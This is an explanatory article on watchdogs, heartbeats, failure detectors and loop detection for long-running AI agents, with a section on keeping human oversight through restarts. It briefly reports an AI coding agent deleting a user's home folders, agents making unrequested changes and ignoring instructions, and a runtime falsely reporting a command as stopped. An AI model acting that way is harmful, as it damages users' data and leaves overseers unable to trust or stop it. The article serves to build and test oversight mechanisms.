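# Watchdogs and automatic recovery for AI agents: what they guarantee and how recovery is tested

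## What is a watchdog for an AI agent?

A watchdog for an AI agent is a separate process or device that checks whether the agent's software is running and behaving as expected, and stops or restarts it when a check fails. An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, so it can read files, call online services and change records over many steps without a person typing each instruction. These runs can last for hours or days with nobody at the screen. Programs that run this long halt for many ordinary reasons, such as a dropped connection, an exhausted quota or a command waiting for input that never arrives. A watchdog detects these halts and restarts the software, so an operator doesn't have to.

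Engineers used the same device long before language models, in computers that nobody could reach in time.

### The watchdog timer

In its simplest form, a watchdog is a countdown timer that a program must keep resetting while it runs. Engineers call each reset "kicking the watchdog". The countdown often lasts between a hundredth of a second and a minute. If the program crashes or hangs, the resets stop, the countdown reaches zero, and the timer triggers a corrective action, usually a reboot. In a machine with moving parts, the timer may first switch off motors and heaters. The timer is triggered by missing resets, whatever the cause, and does not diagnose the fault.

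The Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer had an early watchdog called the Night Watchman, which Copps (1968) described in *Recovery from Transient Failures of the Apollo Guidance Computer*. Any program that followed the computer's rules had to check a certain register at short intervals to find out whether more urgent work was waiting. The Night Watchman circuit was wired to this register and forced a restart if too long passed without a check, so a healthy program kicked the watchdog simply by running normally. The restart sent the processor to a fixed address, cleared all output channels (including the commands that turn the engine on and off), and resumed the interrupted programs from stored restart points.

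Copps reported that restart protection took up about 4% of the program memory and that no restart had yet occurred in flight. When the Night Watchman fired, the real failure had probably happened "many, many, many instructions ago", and the program had been running out of control since, so the contents of its working memory were suspect. Every timer has this delay between fault and detection, and the corrective action does not repair damage done during it.

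Later designs monitored more than the kicks. The 1988 survey *Concurrent error detection using watchdog processors* covered small coprocessors that follow the main processor's control flow and memory accesses, and found that such checks detect a large number of errors with less hardware than a full duplicate would need. In ordinary software the kick became the heartbeat, a signal the watched program sends at intervals to show that it is still running. arc42, a project that publishes software architecture templates, lists three usual responses to a missing heartbeat: restart the program, switch to a standby copy, or enter a safe state, where the system can do no further harm. It treats independence as the key property, meaning that the monitor has to run in a separate failure domain so that a failure that stops the watched program does not also stop the monitor.

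### The parts of an agent runtime, and the watchdog outside it

Suppose a company uses an agent to handle support tickets overnight. The agent reads each ticket, looks up the order, updates the customer's record and writes a reply. Before giving a refund, it must ask a member of staff, who approves or refuses.

Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, write such an agent as a pair, ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model and H is the harness (also called the runtime), which is all the software around the model. They split the harness into six components, of which the control loop, the action interface and the store for saved state matter most for a watchdog.

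To work on a ticket, the runtime puts together a request containing standing instructions, the ticket and a list of tools, then makes a model call by sending the request to the company that hosts the model. The model replies with text, which changes nothing by itself. The loop, the program at the centre of the runtime, reads the text and determines whether it specifies an action or ends the job. If it specifies an action, the runtime checks whether the agent may perform it without approval, then starts a tool, which is a program that queries the order database, changes the record or sends the email. The runtime includes the tool's result in the next request, and the loop repeats. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) calls each round a step. Joshi's own desktop runtime, Crewroom, ends a turn after about 100 steps.

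The runtime saves its state as it runs. Crewroom uses an append-only log and records each call with side effects before the tool starts, so a crash leaves a record of what was in progress. The last part is the supervisor, which starts, stops and restarts the runtime under a stated policy. Crewroom's supervisor stops restarting the runtime after three exits in a row and shows the last error. *Wactorz* (2026), a system whose agents run model-written code, keeps retrying with delays that grow to as much as an hour, on the reasoning that most outages end and that an agent it stopped restarting would stay down until someone noticed.

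The watchdog runs in a separate process, preferably on another machine. It receives heartbeats from the loop or checks traces left by the runtime, such as the time of the last log entry. When a check fails, it signals the supervisor to act. Some systems combine the watchdog and supervisor in one program. *Wactorz* separates them, with a supervisor that restarts crashed agents and a monitor that tracks heartbeats and restarts unhealthy ones. A watchdog can also be very simple, as in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), where a separate scheduler checks how long ago the last session was active and reboots any session that has stalled past its normal period.

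*Big Brains, Tiny Board* (2026) describes a laboratory camera system, run with the help of an AI agent, that photographs developing fruit flies. At one stage, a loop with no watchdog captured the images from a live-stream service. Someone stopped that service during unrelated work on the dashboard. Nothing restarted the capture, and the series lost 51 hours of images before anyone noticed. The capture loop had failed, not the agent, but the builders also concluded that the agent would sometimes be disconnected and unable to report an outage. They gave the capture its own supervisor, added a check for stalls, and set up an external heartbeat, a regular signal that triggers an alarm if it stops. In a later 26-day run, the system kept taking pictures even though the agent was offline for eleven days.

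### Four faults

The simplest fault is a crash, in which the process ends. Joshi lists a typical cause, in which an account reaches its usage limit just as a turn begins, the error surfaces outside the code that should handle it, and the engine crashes.

In a stall, the runtime still exists but its task makes no progress. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (2026), a report on agents that run jobs on supercomputers, describes an example. An agent started awk, a text-processing command, without naming an input file, so the command waited for typed input that never came. The agent's process stayed alive after its last reply until the command ended. In one run, this happened to two agents and lasted 941 and 1,461 seconds.

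An agent stuck in an endless loop still appears active. *VIGIL* (2025), which proposes a second runtime to watch and repair the first, mentions assistants that repeatedly call a failing service. A step limit should end such a loop, but Joshi notes a bug in which one path through the loop skips the step counter, so the turn never reaches the limit.

The remaining fault is a wrong action at normal speed. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) describes a case involving Gemini CLI, a command-line coding agent. A user asked for the skeleton of a new project, clicked "allow always" on a stuck package install, and then watched the agent delete their home folders. No process was hung during the deletion. The ticket agent would have the same kind of fault if it wrote the wrong address into two hundred customer records at its usual pace.

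Whether a plain timer detects these faults depends on which part of the runtime resets it. Many programs send heartbeats from a background thread, which runs independently of the main work. The loop can instead send a heartbeat after each finished step.

| Fault | Heartbeat from a background thread | Heartbeat after each finished step |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Timer fires | Timer fires |
| Stall in a tool or model call | No reaction | Timer fires |
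| Endless loop of model and tool calls | No reaction | No reaction |
| Wrong action at normal speed | No reaction | No reaction |

The table leaves out some mixed cases. If the whole process freezes, the background thread freezes too, so the timer does fire. A loop inside a single step counts as a stall because the code never reaches the next heartbeat. But an agent that keeps repeating complete steps resets the timer each time, just as a productive agent does. To catch this, a monitor has to count the repetitions or compare the steps. The monitor in *AutoSOTA* (2026), an automated research system, limits the number of rounds as well as the running time.

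The right-hand column also has a drawback. Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* that an agent can be healthy while its task waits for a person's approval, which a check that reports only "alive" or "dead" cannot express. If the ticket agent is waiting at three in the morning for someone to approve a refund, it finishes no steps, and a timer on the loop would restart it even though it is right to wait. Deciding how long a silence should count as a fault is a separate problem.

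### Safety, liveness and what a restart is for

Computer scientists sort the promises one can make about a running program into two classes. A safety property is a promise that something bad never happens, such as the agent paying a refund without approval. A liveness property is a promise that something good eventually happens, such as every ticket getting an answer. A breach of safety happens at a definite moment and can't be undone by anything the program does afterwards, while a breach of liveness has no definite moment, because the answer might still come however long a ticket has waited. Safety properties like the refund rule aren't enough on their own, because a useless agent that does nothing would satisfy all of them.

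Engineers who work on dependable systems use "safety" in a related but looser sense. *Concurrent Error Detection Using Watchdog Processors* (Majzik, 1996) defines it as avoiding catastrophic consequences for the environment, and lists it beside availability, a system's readiness for use.

A restart mainly serves liveness: it lets a dead or stuck runtime make progress again, so the agent can resume working through its queue of tickets. It does not undo earlier actions, such as sending an email or deleting a folder. It can even endanger safety. For instance, if the runtime died after changing an account but before recording the result, the new runtime may make the change again. These effects depend largely on how far the new runtime can rely on a checkpoint, a saved copy of the agent's state.

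Stopping an agent serves safety but reduces liveness, because an agent in a safe state answers no tickets until somebody comes in. The Apollo restart served both to some degree, since it cleared the output channels before resuming any work. Copps explained that after a failure nobody could be certain what those channels held.

A watchdog timer replaces the promise that the agent will "eventually" make progress with a deadline, such as "the agent finishes a step at least every ten minutes". No device can detect a breach of the original promise, because the progress may still come later. A deadline is breached at a definite moment, which makes it strictly speaking a safety property and allows a machine to enforce it. A healthy agent that takes more than ten minutes over a step also breaches the deadline.

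### Continued oversight

An agent could meet both kinds of promise and still leave the people responsible for it unable to control it. Suppose that after a restart the ticket agent answers every ticket and issues no wrong refunds, but the stop button on the staff's screen still points to the old process. The button no longer stops the agent, and the staff may not find out until they need it. Continued oversight is the lasting ability of authorised people to see what an agent does, correct it and stop it. Recovery without a person present can put this ability at risk, because the software that provides it may be the software that has just restarted.

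The Apollo designers provided for all three. A light on the astronauts' display came on after a restart, and more warning lights came on if several restarts happened close together. If the program showed signs of memory loss, the crew could reload the working memory with help from the ground. Stopping the computer was harder, because a restart that ran into the same fault again could repeat in such a tight loop that the computer no longer read its keyboard, and even switching the power off did not necessarily break the loop. So before attempting any recovery, the restart code checked whether the astronaut was holding down two particular keys, and if so it went inert.

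An agent runtime can report that it has stopped a command when the command is still running. Joshi pressed Ctrl-C, the usual keystroke for stopping a program, while Crewroom was running a 30-second command in a mode without a window. The runtime immediately reported "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and completed its side effect. The process then exited with code 0, which conventionally means success. This happened in all three trials. The trials covered only one runtime, tested by its own builder, but they show that seeing what an agent is doing and stopping it can fail together, since anyone who read the report would have believed that the stop had worked. Joshi also describes a hazard specific to recovery, not confirmed by a test, in which a marker left by a crash remains after a deliberate stop and the next restart resumes work that a person had ended.

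Gosmar and colleagues propose a common format for status reports from many agents. In this format, which is still a working draft, a state set by an operator or a guardrail takes precedence over what the agent reports about itself. They give a practical reason for the format and also a legal one, since the European Union's AI Act requires record-keeping and effective human oversight for high-risk systems.

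For the ticket agent, the three abilities amount to details that staff can check in the morning. Suppose the watchdog restarted the runtime at 3:10 a.m. The log should show the restart and the ticket that was open at the time. Refund requests from before the restart should still be waiting for a decision, and staff should be able to correct any record the agent changed in error. If a colleague told the agent at midnight to leave one customer's account alone, the restarted copy has to follow that instruction too.

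## How does a watchdog tell a stalled agent from a slow one?

Stalled and slow agents both look quiet from outside, so a watchdog has to infer the difference from signals the runtime produces. If it relies on the signals that are easiest to collect, it misses most stalls. Using signals closer to the agent's work catches more of them but requires task-specific code, and even then a long silence can come from a slow step.

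### Four signals, from weakest to strongest

The weakest signal is that the process exists. The operating system can confirm this at once, and the check detects crashes but misses every stall. It can also miss a crash if the watchdog checks the wrong process. Gas Town, Steve Yegge's system in which AI agents supervise other AI agents, runs its agents in tmux, a program that keeps terminal sessions open in the background. Its *Daemon/Boot/Deacon Watchdog Chain* lists a known fault called a zombie session, in which the tmux session is still open but Claude, the AI agent inside it, has died. The daemon, a plain background program that does the checking, tested only whether the session existed, so it treated the dead agent as live. The leftover session then blocked a restart until somebody killed it.

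A fresh heartbeat is better evidence because it shows that some code ran recently, although that code may only be a background thread. Heartbeats can also go stale while the agent is fine. Gas Town keeps three separate heartbeat records for different readers. In one incident, a healthy agent refreshed one record while another aged past its threshold. Such mismatches cause false "stuck agent" reports. The third record is a label that only certain commands update, so it can stay stale for hours during a very long turn. Gas Town's *Heartbeats* therefore tells people who write monitoring scripts never to declare an agent stuck from one record alone, and to check the terminal for recent activity first.

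The next stronger signal is growing output. A watchdog can check whether the log file or the terminal text has changed in the last few minutes. This check detects a command that waits forever for typed input, because the command prints nothing. It misses a tool that prints the same connection error every ten seconds. It also raises false alarms, because a database query may print nothing until it finishes, and a model may reason for several minutes before it returns any text.

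The strongest of the four signals is that the task's own state advances. For the ticket agent, this could be a rise in the number of finished steps in the log or the number of tickets closed. A hung tool can't increase either number. But the watchdog has to read the task's records, and its author has to decide what counts as an advance. A plain count of steps keeps rising in an endless loop, and it stays the same during a long but legitimate step or a wait for approval.

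The runtime can help the watchdog recognize a waiting agent by reporting the agent's state with the heartbeat. Gas Town's worker agents send one of four states: working, idle, exiting or stuck. This distinguishes an idle agent from a busy one, but an agent that hangs during a step can't update its last report, so the record still shows "working".

### Why silence is ambiguous

Computer scientists studied this problem in networks of ordinary computers, where a machine that has stopped answering may be dead or slow. In 1985, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson published a proof about consensus, the task of getting several computers to agree on one value. They showed that in an asynchronous system, where there is no upper limit on how long a message or a processing step can take, no deterministic procedure can guarantee consensus if even one computer might crash. Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure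 Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), trace this result to the difficulty of determining whether a process has crashed or is only "very slow".

Their answer was to accept detectors that make mistakes and to define exactly which mistakes are tolerable. A failure detector in their sense is a component that keeps a list of processes it currently suspects of having crashed, and it may take a process off the list again. They judge it by two properties:

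- *Completeness* concerns missed crashes. In the strong form, every working process eventually suspects every crashed process, permanently. In the weak form, it is enough that some working process does so.
- *Accuracy* concerns false alarms. In the strong form, the detector never suspects a process before it crashes. In the weak form, there is at least one working process that it never suspects. Each form also has an "eventual" version, which only has to hold from some point in time onwards.

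Two kinds of completeness and four kinds of accuracy give eight classes of detector. Most of these distinctions don't matter when one watchdog monitors one agent. Ideally, the watchdog always detects a dead agent (completeness) and never suspects a live one (accuracy). It could meet the first goal alone by always suspecting the agent, or the second alone by never suspecting it, but neither approach would help an operator tell whether the agent is dead.

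When delays have no limit, no timeout can guarantee that a watchdog detects every dead agent and never raises a false alarm. Suppose the watchdog suspects the agent after T minutes of silence. A healthy agent's next heartbeat could take longer than T to arrive, and until it does, the watchdog has received exactly the same messages as if the agent had died. It has to act the same way in both cases, so it either raises a false alarm about the healthy agent or misses the dead one. A larger T doesn't remove the problem, because a healthy agent can be silent for longer than that too, and a watchdog that waits forever never detects anything.

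Chandra and Toueg describe a common workaround. Whenever a heartbeat arrives from a process the detector already suspects, the detector withdraws the suspicion and lengthens the timeout for that process. In a fully asynchronous system, false alarms may still continue forever, but in many practical systems the timeout eventually exceeds any delay that occurs, and the false alarms stop for at least long enough to get the work done.

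An agent's runtime can also impose time limits on steps that have none. If it aborts every model call after five minutes and every tool call after ten, a step made of one of each has a maximum length, and a silence well beyond fifteen minutes is evidence of a fault. This holds only while the code that enforces the limits works. The runtime also still can't tell a slow call from a stalled one, so it will abort a legitimate tool call that needs eleven minutes.

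Chandra and Toueg designed their algorithms so that a persistently wrong detector could stop progress but could never make two computers decide on different values. In their model, a wrongly suspected process keeps working correctly. A watchdog that restarts its suspects is closer to Isis, an older system they mention, which forced wrongly suspected processes to crash. To the rest of the system, such a detector never seems to make a mistake, because every process it suspects is soon dead. For agents, this holds only if the restart ends the old runtime, since otherwise two copies may work on the same tickets.

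### What a timeout costs

Since some error is unavoidable, the operator has to choose between slow detection and false alarms. With Gas Town's settings, a stall can go unnoticed for up to 18 minutes after the last heartbeat. Its check runs every 3 minutes and treats a heartbeat as very stale after 15 minutes, so a heartbeat just under 15 minutes old at one check isn't flagged until the next. The average delay is about 16.5 minutes if checks fall at random times.

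The longest delay equals the threshold plus the interval between checks. With a 15-minute threshold, checking every minute instead of every three would only cut the worst case from 18 minutes to 16. A lower threshold shortens the delay much more but causes more false alarms.

That price grows with the length of the run. Let p be the probability that a legitimate step exceeds the threshold, and n the number of steps. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

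1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 legitimate step in 1,000 exceeds the watchdog's threshold, the chance that a 400-step run is wrongly flagged as stalled at least once is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 33%. To reduce that chance to 1%, the operator would need a threshold that only about 1 legitimate step in 40,000 exceeds.

Most alarms may be false even if the watchdog wrongly flags only about one step in a thousand. If one run in twenty contains a real stall, a hundred runs of 400 steps will produce five real alarms and about forty false ones, so about eight in nine alarms are false. An operator who learns this will probably stop responding to alarms.

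Steps aren't fully independent in practice. When the company that hosts the model has a slow hour, many steps run long at the same time. The average number of false alarms stays the same, but they are concentrated in fewer runs and may occur in every agent that uses the model at once. A watchdog that restarts all of those agents would add load to an already slow service.

A day of testing can be too short to check a threshold. arc42 suggests running the system under peak load for a period such as 24 hours and requiring zero unnecessary restarts. At one step a minute, the ticket agent would complete 1,440 steps in 24 hours. With the error rate above, one step in 1,000, it would pass the test by luck about 24% of the time.

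### Timeouts that adapt

A fixed timeout also ignores changing conditions. A two-minute silence is suspicious if steps normally take ten seconds, but it may be normal on an evening when the model service is slow. Adaptive detectors set the timeout from recently observed delays. *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector* (Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues, 2004) proposed a well-known one. It outputs a number, φ, that rises as the silence lengthens, rather than a yes-or-no verdict, and each application chooses the value at which it acts.

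The detector records the arrival times of recent heartbeats, for instance the last 1,000, and calculates the mean and variance of the gaps between them. It then assumes that gaps follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with that mean and variance. From this curve it calculates P_later(t), the probability that a heartbeat arrives more than t seconds after the previous one. The suspicion level is

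φ = −log₁₀ P_later(time now − time of last heartbeat)

The logarithm turns small probabilities into a convenient scale. About 10% of a healthy agent's gaps last long enough to reach φ = 1, about 1% reach φ = 2, and about 0.1% reach φ = 3. A watchdog that acts at one of these thresholds will mistake that share of healthy gaps for stalls. These figures are not the probability that an agent is still alive once its gap has reached the threshold.

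Suppose the ticket agent's steps take 60 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 20 seconds. Then φ reaches 1 after about 86 seconds of silence, 2 after 107 seconds and 3 after 122 seconds. If the model service slows down and both figures double, the silence needed for φ = 3 automatically doubles to about four minutes once the new gaps have filled the record.

A watchdog can also respond in stages as φ rises. Hayashibara and colleagues give the example of a master program that hands out jobs to workers. At a low φ it stops sending new jobs to a silent worker, at a medium φ it gives the worker's unfinished jobs to others, and at a high φ it removes the worker from its list. For the ticket agent, the watchdog could hold back new tickets at a low φ and restart the agent at a high one.

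They tested the detector for a week in April 2004 between a computer in Switzerland and one in Japan. The Swiss machine sent nearly 6 million heartbeats, about ten a second. Neither machine failed, so every failure the detector suspected was a false alarm. About 0.4% of the heartbeats never arrived, and the longest run of losses was 1,093 heartbeats, or about two minutes. The detector performed about as well as an earlier adaptive design by Chen and others, slightly better when set to react fast and slightly worse when set to react cautiously.

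The experiment also shows that φ doesn't reliably give the actual error rate. By the formula, a threshold of φ = 8 should produce one mistake in a hundred million gaps between heartbeats. Lost heartbeats were far more common than that, and the bell curve fitted to ordinary gaps doesn't account for them. Mistakes fell sharply as the threshold rose from 8 to 12, because single lost heartbeats stopped triggering suspicions.

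This is probably worse for agents, since the length of their steps varies much more than the time between heartbeats on a network. Suppose an agent's steps last one minute, except for 1 in 100 that lasts ten minutes because it builds a large report. The mean is 1.09 minutes and the standard deviation about 0.9 minutes, so φ reaches 3 after just under four minutes. At that threshold, the formula predicts one false alarm in 1,000 steps, but every ten-minute report triggers one, so the actual rate is one in 100. Just before the report is ready, φ is near 23, which implies that the agent has almost certainly stalled. Keeping separate timing records for each kind of step would help, if the runtime reports which kind is in progress.

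The method is widely used for ordinary servers. Pekko, a toolkit for distributed programs, uses it with one heartbeat a second by default, according to Apache Pekko's *Phi Accrual Failure Detector*. The University of Illinois' *Suspicion Mechanisms in Cassandra* reports that in the Cassandra database, a threshold of 5 detects failures after 10 to 15 seconds in practice. The 1985 proof still applies to the method, and Hayashibara and colleagues state that a detector of this kind can only offer probabilities.

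### Partial failures

All these detectors treat a program as either alive or dead. Large programs often fail only in part, and better heartbeat statistics don't help then because the heartbeats still arrive on time. In *Gray Failure*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) use that name for subtle faults of this kind in Microsoft's cloud and blame them for most of its major availability breakdowns. They consider "differential observability" the typical feature, which means that the failure detectors register nothing while the applications that depend on the system are already having problems.

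Lou and colleagues describe an incident with ZooKeeper, a service that other programs use to coordinate with each other. Clients could still read data, but their writes timed out for more than ten minutes. The leading server passed ZooKeeper's health check throughout, in which the operator sends "RUOK" and a working server answers "IMOK". A network problem had blocked the server while it was sending a copy of its data to another machine and holding a lock that every write needed. The health check still passed because the code that answered it didn't need the lock.

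*Understanding, Detecting and Localizing Partial Failures in Large System Software* (Lou, Huang and Smith, 2020) examined 100 partial failures, 20 from each of five widely used server programs. In 48 of them, some function was stuck but the process could still answer heartbeats in time. Another 17 made an operation extremely slow, and 15 lost data or produced wrong results without an error message. In 68 cases, the process needed a restart or a repair to recover. Developers took a median of six days and five hours to find the cause.

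The sample shows that a heartbeat is poor evidence about the parts of a program that don't send it. An agent's runtime has the same structure, with a loop, tools, network connections and a log that can each block while the rest continues. The sample came from bug reports marked critical, so it doesn't show how common partial failures are compared with crashes.

### Watchdogs that imitate the program

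A watchdog can detect such failures if it does the same things as the program and gets stuck in the same places. *Comprehensive and Efficient Runtime Checking in System Software through Watchdogs* (Lou, Huang and Smith, 2019) compares three ways of writing a check and rates them using Chandra and Toueg's two terms.

| Check | How it works | Completeness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Calls the program from outside like a customer, with prepared input | Weak | Perfect |
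| Signal | Monitors an indicator such as memory use or queue length | Modest | Weak |
| Mimic | Runs important operations from inside the program, with current data | Strong | Strong |

A probe is accurate because a failed request means the program isn't doing what it should, but it covers only the requests somebody thought to test. Signals can mislead because a full queue may only mean heavy load. The disk check in HDFS, a distributed file system, is an example of the mimic type. It originally checked only folder permissions, but its developers later changed it to create files and write to them the way the real program does.

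Writing such checks by hand is slow, so the same researchers built OmegaGen, a tool that generates them from a program's source code. It searches for loops that run indefinitely and picks out the operations inside them that depend on the program's environment, such as writing to a disk, using the network or waiting for a lock. It turns these into small checks that run alongside the main program, and adds hooks to the main program that pass them current data. A check that writes to a file uses a separate test file in the same folder, so it encounters the same disk faults without damaging real data. If an operation fails or takes longer than four seconds, the watchdog repeats the check to rule out a temporary glitch, then reports the fault and its location in the code.

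The 2020 study tested this on 22 real partial failures that the researchers had reproduced in six large systems. The systems' built-in heartbeats could not handle any of them. OmegaGen's checks detected 20, with a median detection time of 4.2 seconds, and located the fault at least roughly in 18. The researchers also wrote four other kinds of detector for comparison. The best of these, a signal checker, detected 11 failures, and the four together detected 14. One of the two failures that OmegaGen missed was in Yarn, a program that assigns jobs to machines. Yarn kept sending work to a machine whose network address it couldn't look up. The faulty operation mainly built data in memory, which OmegaGen's rules had classed as harmless. The signal checker caught both failures that OmegaGen missed, which is a reason to use several kinds of check together.

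These results probably overstate the tool's performance somewhat. Seven of the 22 failures came from the same collection of 100 that had guided its design, and eight of the 20 detections depended on rules the researchers had added for particular systems. But the checks also took only 4.7 seconds to detect a previously unknown bug in the then-latest version of ZooKeeper, while the administration tool still showed the leading server as working.

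The checks raised no false alarms in 12 hours of moderate load. Under heavy load or with brief, harmless errors, up to 1.2% of checks gave a false alarm. An extra step that tests whether the fault has real consequences cut this to at most 0.07%, but at that rate a single check that runs every second would still produce about sixty false alarms a day. Shortening the timeout from four seconds to 100 milliseconds let the watchdog find the ZooKeeper fault in half a second, but it also caused six false alarms in five minutes. The checks slowed the main programs by 5.0% to 6.6%.

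A watchdog that imitates the ticket agent could make a short model call with the agent's account, read a test order through the same database connection and write a line to a test log. Within seconds, these checks would reveal an exhausted quota, an expired password or a blocked database, which a heartbeat from a background thread would miss. They wouldn't show whether a particular step is stuck. OmegaGen can imitate a server because the server's operations are fixed in its code, but an agent chooses its commands as it runs, and a watchdog can't safely repeat an arbitrary command to see how long it takes.

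### A model as the judge: Gas Town's three tiers

When an experienced operator wonders whether an agent is stuck, they usually look at its screen. A half-written report suggests that the agent is working, and a line that asks "Overwrite? (y/n)" suggests that it isn't. Gas Town hands this judgement to a language model. Its watchdog has three tiers:

- The *daemon* is an ordinary program without a model. Every three minutes it runs a round of checks and starts Boot.
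- *Boot* is a short-lived AI agent. It starts afresh each time, makes one decision about whether the Deacon needs attention, and exits.
- The *Deacon* is a long-running AI agent that patrols continuously, watches over the agents that look after individual projects, and updates a heartbeat file at the start of each round.

Boot checks whether the Deacon's session is alive, how old its heartbeat is, whether it has unread messages, and what its terminal shows. If the session is dead, Boot exits and the daemon starts a new one. If the heartbeat is less than 5 minutes old, Boot does nothing. Between 5 and 15 minutes, Boot sends a reminder if messages are waiting. After 15 minutes, Boot sends a message to wake the Deacon. A false alarm at this stage does little harm, because a healthy Deacon only receives an unnecessary message.

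Gas Town explains its design by describing two alternatives it rejected. In the first, the daemon would have done everything with fixed rules. Ordinary code can check whether a session exists, but it can't interpret the text in a terminal, so it can't distinguish an agent that is "composing large artifact" from one "hung on tool prompt". The second would have merged Boot into the Deacon, but a hung Deacon can't detect that it has hung. Waking the Deacon every three minutes when there is nothing to do would also waste money, because it accumulates text as it runs and rereading that text costs money each time. Boot costs less to wake because it always starts with an empty memory.

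The argument is plausible, but the documents support it only with reasoning and don't report how often Boot judges correctly. A check every three minutes means up to 480 judgements a day, so even a model that mistook a healthy Deacon for a stuck one only once in 1,000 judgements would make that mistake on more than one day in three. The published decision rules also make little use of the model. They all depend on the session, the age of the heartbeat and the messages, which ordinary code could read, and none specifies how the terminal text should affect the outcome. When tmux isn't available, Gas Town runs Boot as ordinary code, which starts dead sessions and restarts any agent with a stale heartbeat.

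Gas Town's *Dog Infrastructure* describes a fixed procedure for deciding whether to kill a session, without using a model. After somebody files a request to terminate the session, a small program sends the agent a message asking it to reply "ALIVE" and waits 60 seconds. If the agent doesn't reply, the program asks again and waits 120 seconds, then asks a third time and waits 240 seconds. The program searches the terminal for "ALIVE", ignoring the word in its own message, and cancels the request if it finds a reply. After seven minutes without an answer, it kills the session.

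Added to the earlier 18 minutes, this allows up to 25 minutes between the last heartbeat and the end of a stalled session, if the request follows at once. The extra time gives a slow agent three chances to show that it is alive. But an agent that can't read messages during a ten-minute tool call would miss all three, and the program would kill it in the middle of legitimate work.

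## How is an agent that runs but misbehaves detected?

An agent that keeps repeating a useless step or works on the wrong task still sends normal heartbeats. To detect either problem, a monitor has to check the agent's resource use, its actions and their results, and whether the task has advanced.

*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model found misbehaviour in about 29% of 42,920 sessions of a coding assistant at Meta. The agent didn't follow instructions in 16% of sessions, kept making faulty tool calls in 14%, made changes nobody had requested in nearly 7%, and was stuck in a loop in about 5%. Some sessions had several of these faults. The figures are rough, since the researchers only required that at least 80% of the model's positive verdicts be right. Loops are the easiest of these faults for an ordinary program to detect, because it can recognise repetition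 without understanding the task.

### Limits on turns, time, tokens and money

A hard limit ends a run after a set number of turns, amount of time, number of tokens (the word fragments that providers bill by) or amount of money. For example, *MANTA* (2026), a system of cooperating agents, allows eight rounds of tool calls per stage. When the budget runs out, it makes one last model call without tools, which must produce an answer from the evidence so far, and records why it stopped.

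These limits aren't interchangeable. A turn limit is a poor guide to cost because the model usually processes the whole history again at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model processes about 1.3 million tokens in 50 steps and about 5 million in 100, so doubling the steps roughly quadruples the cost. A money limit caps cost directly, but a cheap loop can still send many emails before reaching it.

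All hard limits react late. If a loop starts at step 5 and the limit is 100, the agent repeats itself for 95 more steps. A lower limit would shorten the loop but would also cut off long, legitimate jobs.

### Loops that a limit doesn't cover

A runtime can also have a limit that never applies to the loop. Hou, Wang and colleagues studied this problem in published agent software in *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026). They define an infinite agentic loop as a failure in which a feedback path keeps triggering model calls, tools, other agents or workflow steps without an effective stopping condition. A feedback path is a route through the program that leads from the result of an action back to the same action.

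The common frameworks for building agents already offer limits, but developers leave them out, disable them, set them to ineffective values or put them in the wrong place. In one assistant published by NVIDIA, the code checks whether the model's reply is empty. If it is, the code adds a message asking for a real output and calls the model again, with no cap on retries. A limit on the agent's steps probably wouldn't help, because all the retries happen inside one step. The reverse also occurs, when a cap of five turns on a helper agent doesn't limit how often the main program starts that helper again.

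The researchers built IAL-Scan, a tool that looks for such paths by static analysis (reading the source code without running it). It translates code written for eight frameworks into a common form and graphs which parts can trigger which others. Then it searches the graph for cycles that reach a costly action or make the stored history grow, and checks whether a limit covers each cycle. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count as a limit, since the model may never produce that output. Finally, a language model filters out weak candidates.

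The tool found 340 candidates in 6,549 projects, and the filter reduced them to 74 reports. Human reviewers confirmed 68 of these, in 47 projects. The other six were false alarms because the code had a limit that was hard to find, such as a framework's default of three iterations. Of the confirmed failures, 17 were uncapped retries, 16 were uncapped tool calls, and 14 were conversations between agents with no turn limit.

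"Confirmed" here means that the reviewers found an unprotected path in the code, whether or not they saw an agent loop. The 47 projects are 0.7% of the total, which probably understates how common the problem is. The researchers found seven failures that their tool had missed, but they looked for misses only in the 264 projects where it had already found candidates.

Static analysis can't determine whether a particular run will loop, or whether a run that stays within its limits is making progress. Hou and colleagues exclude loops that can be recognized only from the meaning of the agent's actions, such as repeatedly rewriting the same paragraph. Their tool also has trouble with stopping rules that depend on outside systems or on checks of ordinary text, and it covers only Python. A runtime monitor has to detect the problems that static analysis misses.

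### Repeated actions

Loop detectors often use hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from text. Identical texts always have the same hash. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a runtime that hashes the tool name and arguments of each call and keeps the 20 most recent hashes. It detects a loop within three repetitions and asks the user whether to allow the call or stop. Its builders added the check after agents kept trying to read a file that didn't exist, because the existing iteration limits took effect much later.

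Even exact repetition is frequent in some models. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counted runs in which an agent made exactly the same call in at least three consecutive turns. These made up 12.4% of one model's runs and 28.9% of another's.

But an agent may have good reason to repeat a call, for instance to rerun a test after changing the code. A better detector therefore compares results as well. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, give each step t the signature

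xₜ = (κ(aₜ), oₜ)

where aₜ is the tool call, κ removes differences in formatting, and oₜ is the observation, meaning the result that came back. A step is a repeat if an earlier step has the same signature. If the call is the same but the result is new, the step doesn't count as a repeat.

*Stop Going in Circles* (2026) pairs each action with the state of the task before it, and intervenes before the agent can take the same action in the same state a third time. The state excludes the step number and the growing history. Both change at every step, even in a loop, so no two states would match if they were included.

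A repeat is only weak evidence that a run will fail. Chen and colleagues tested six models on tasks that need many tool calls. On average, 59.5% of runs with at least one repeat failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without any. If a watchdog had ended every run at its first repeat, about four in ten of the runs it ended would otherwise have succeeded. OpenHands, a coding agent that they cite, waits until the same action has returned the same observation four times in a row.

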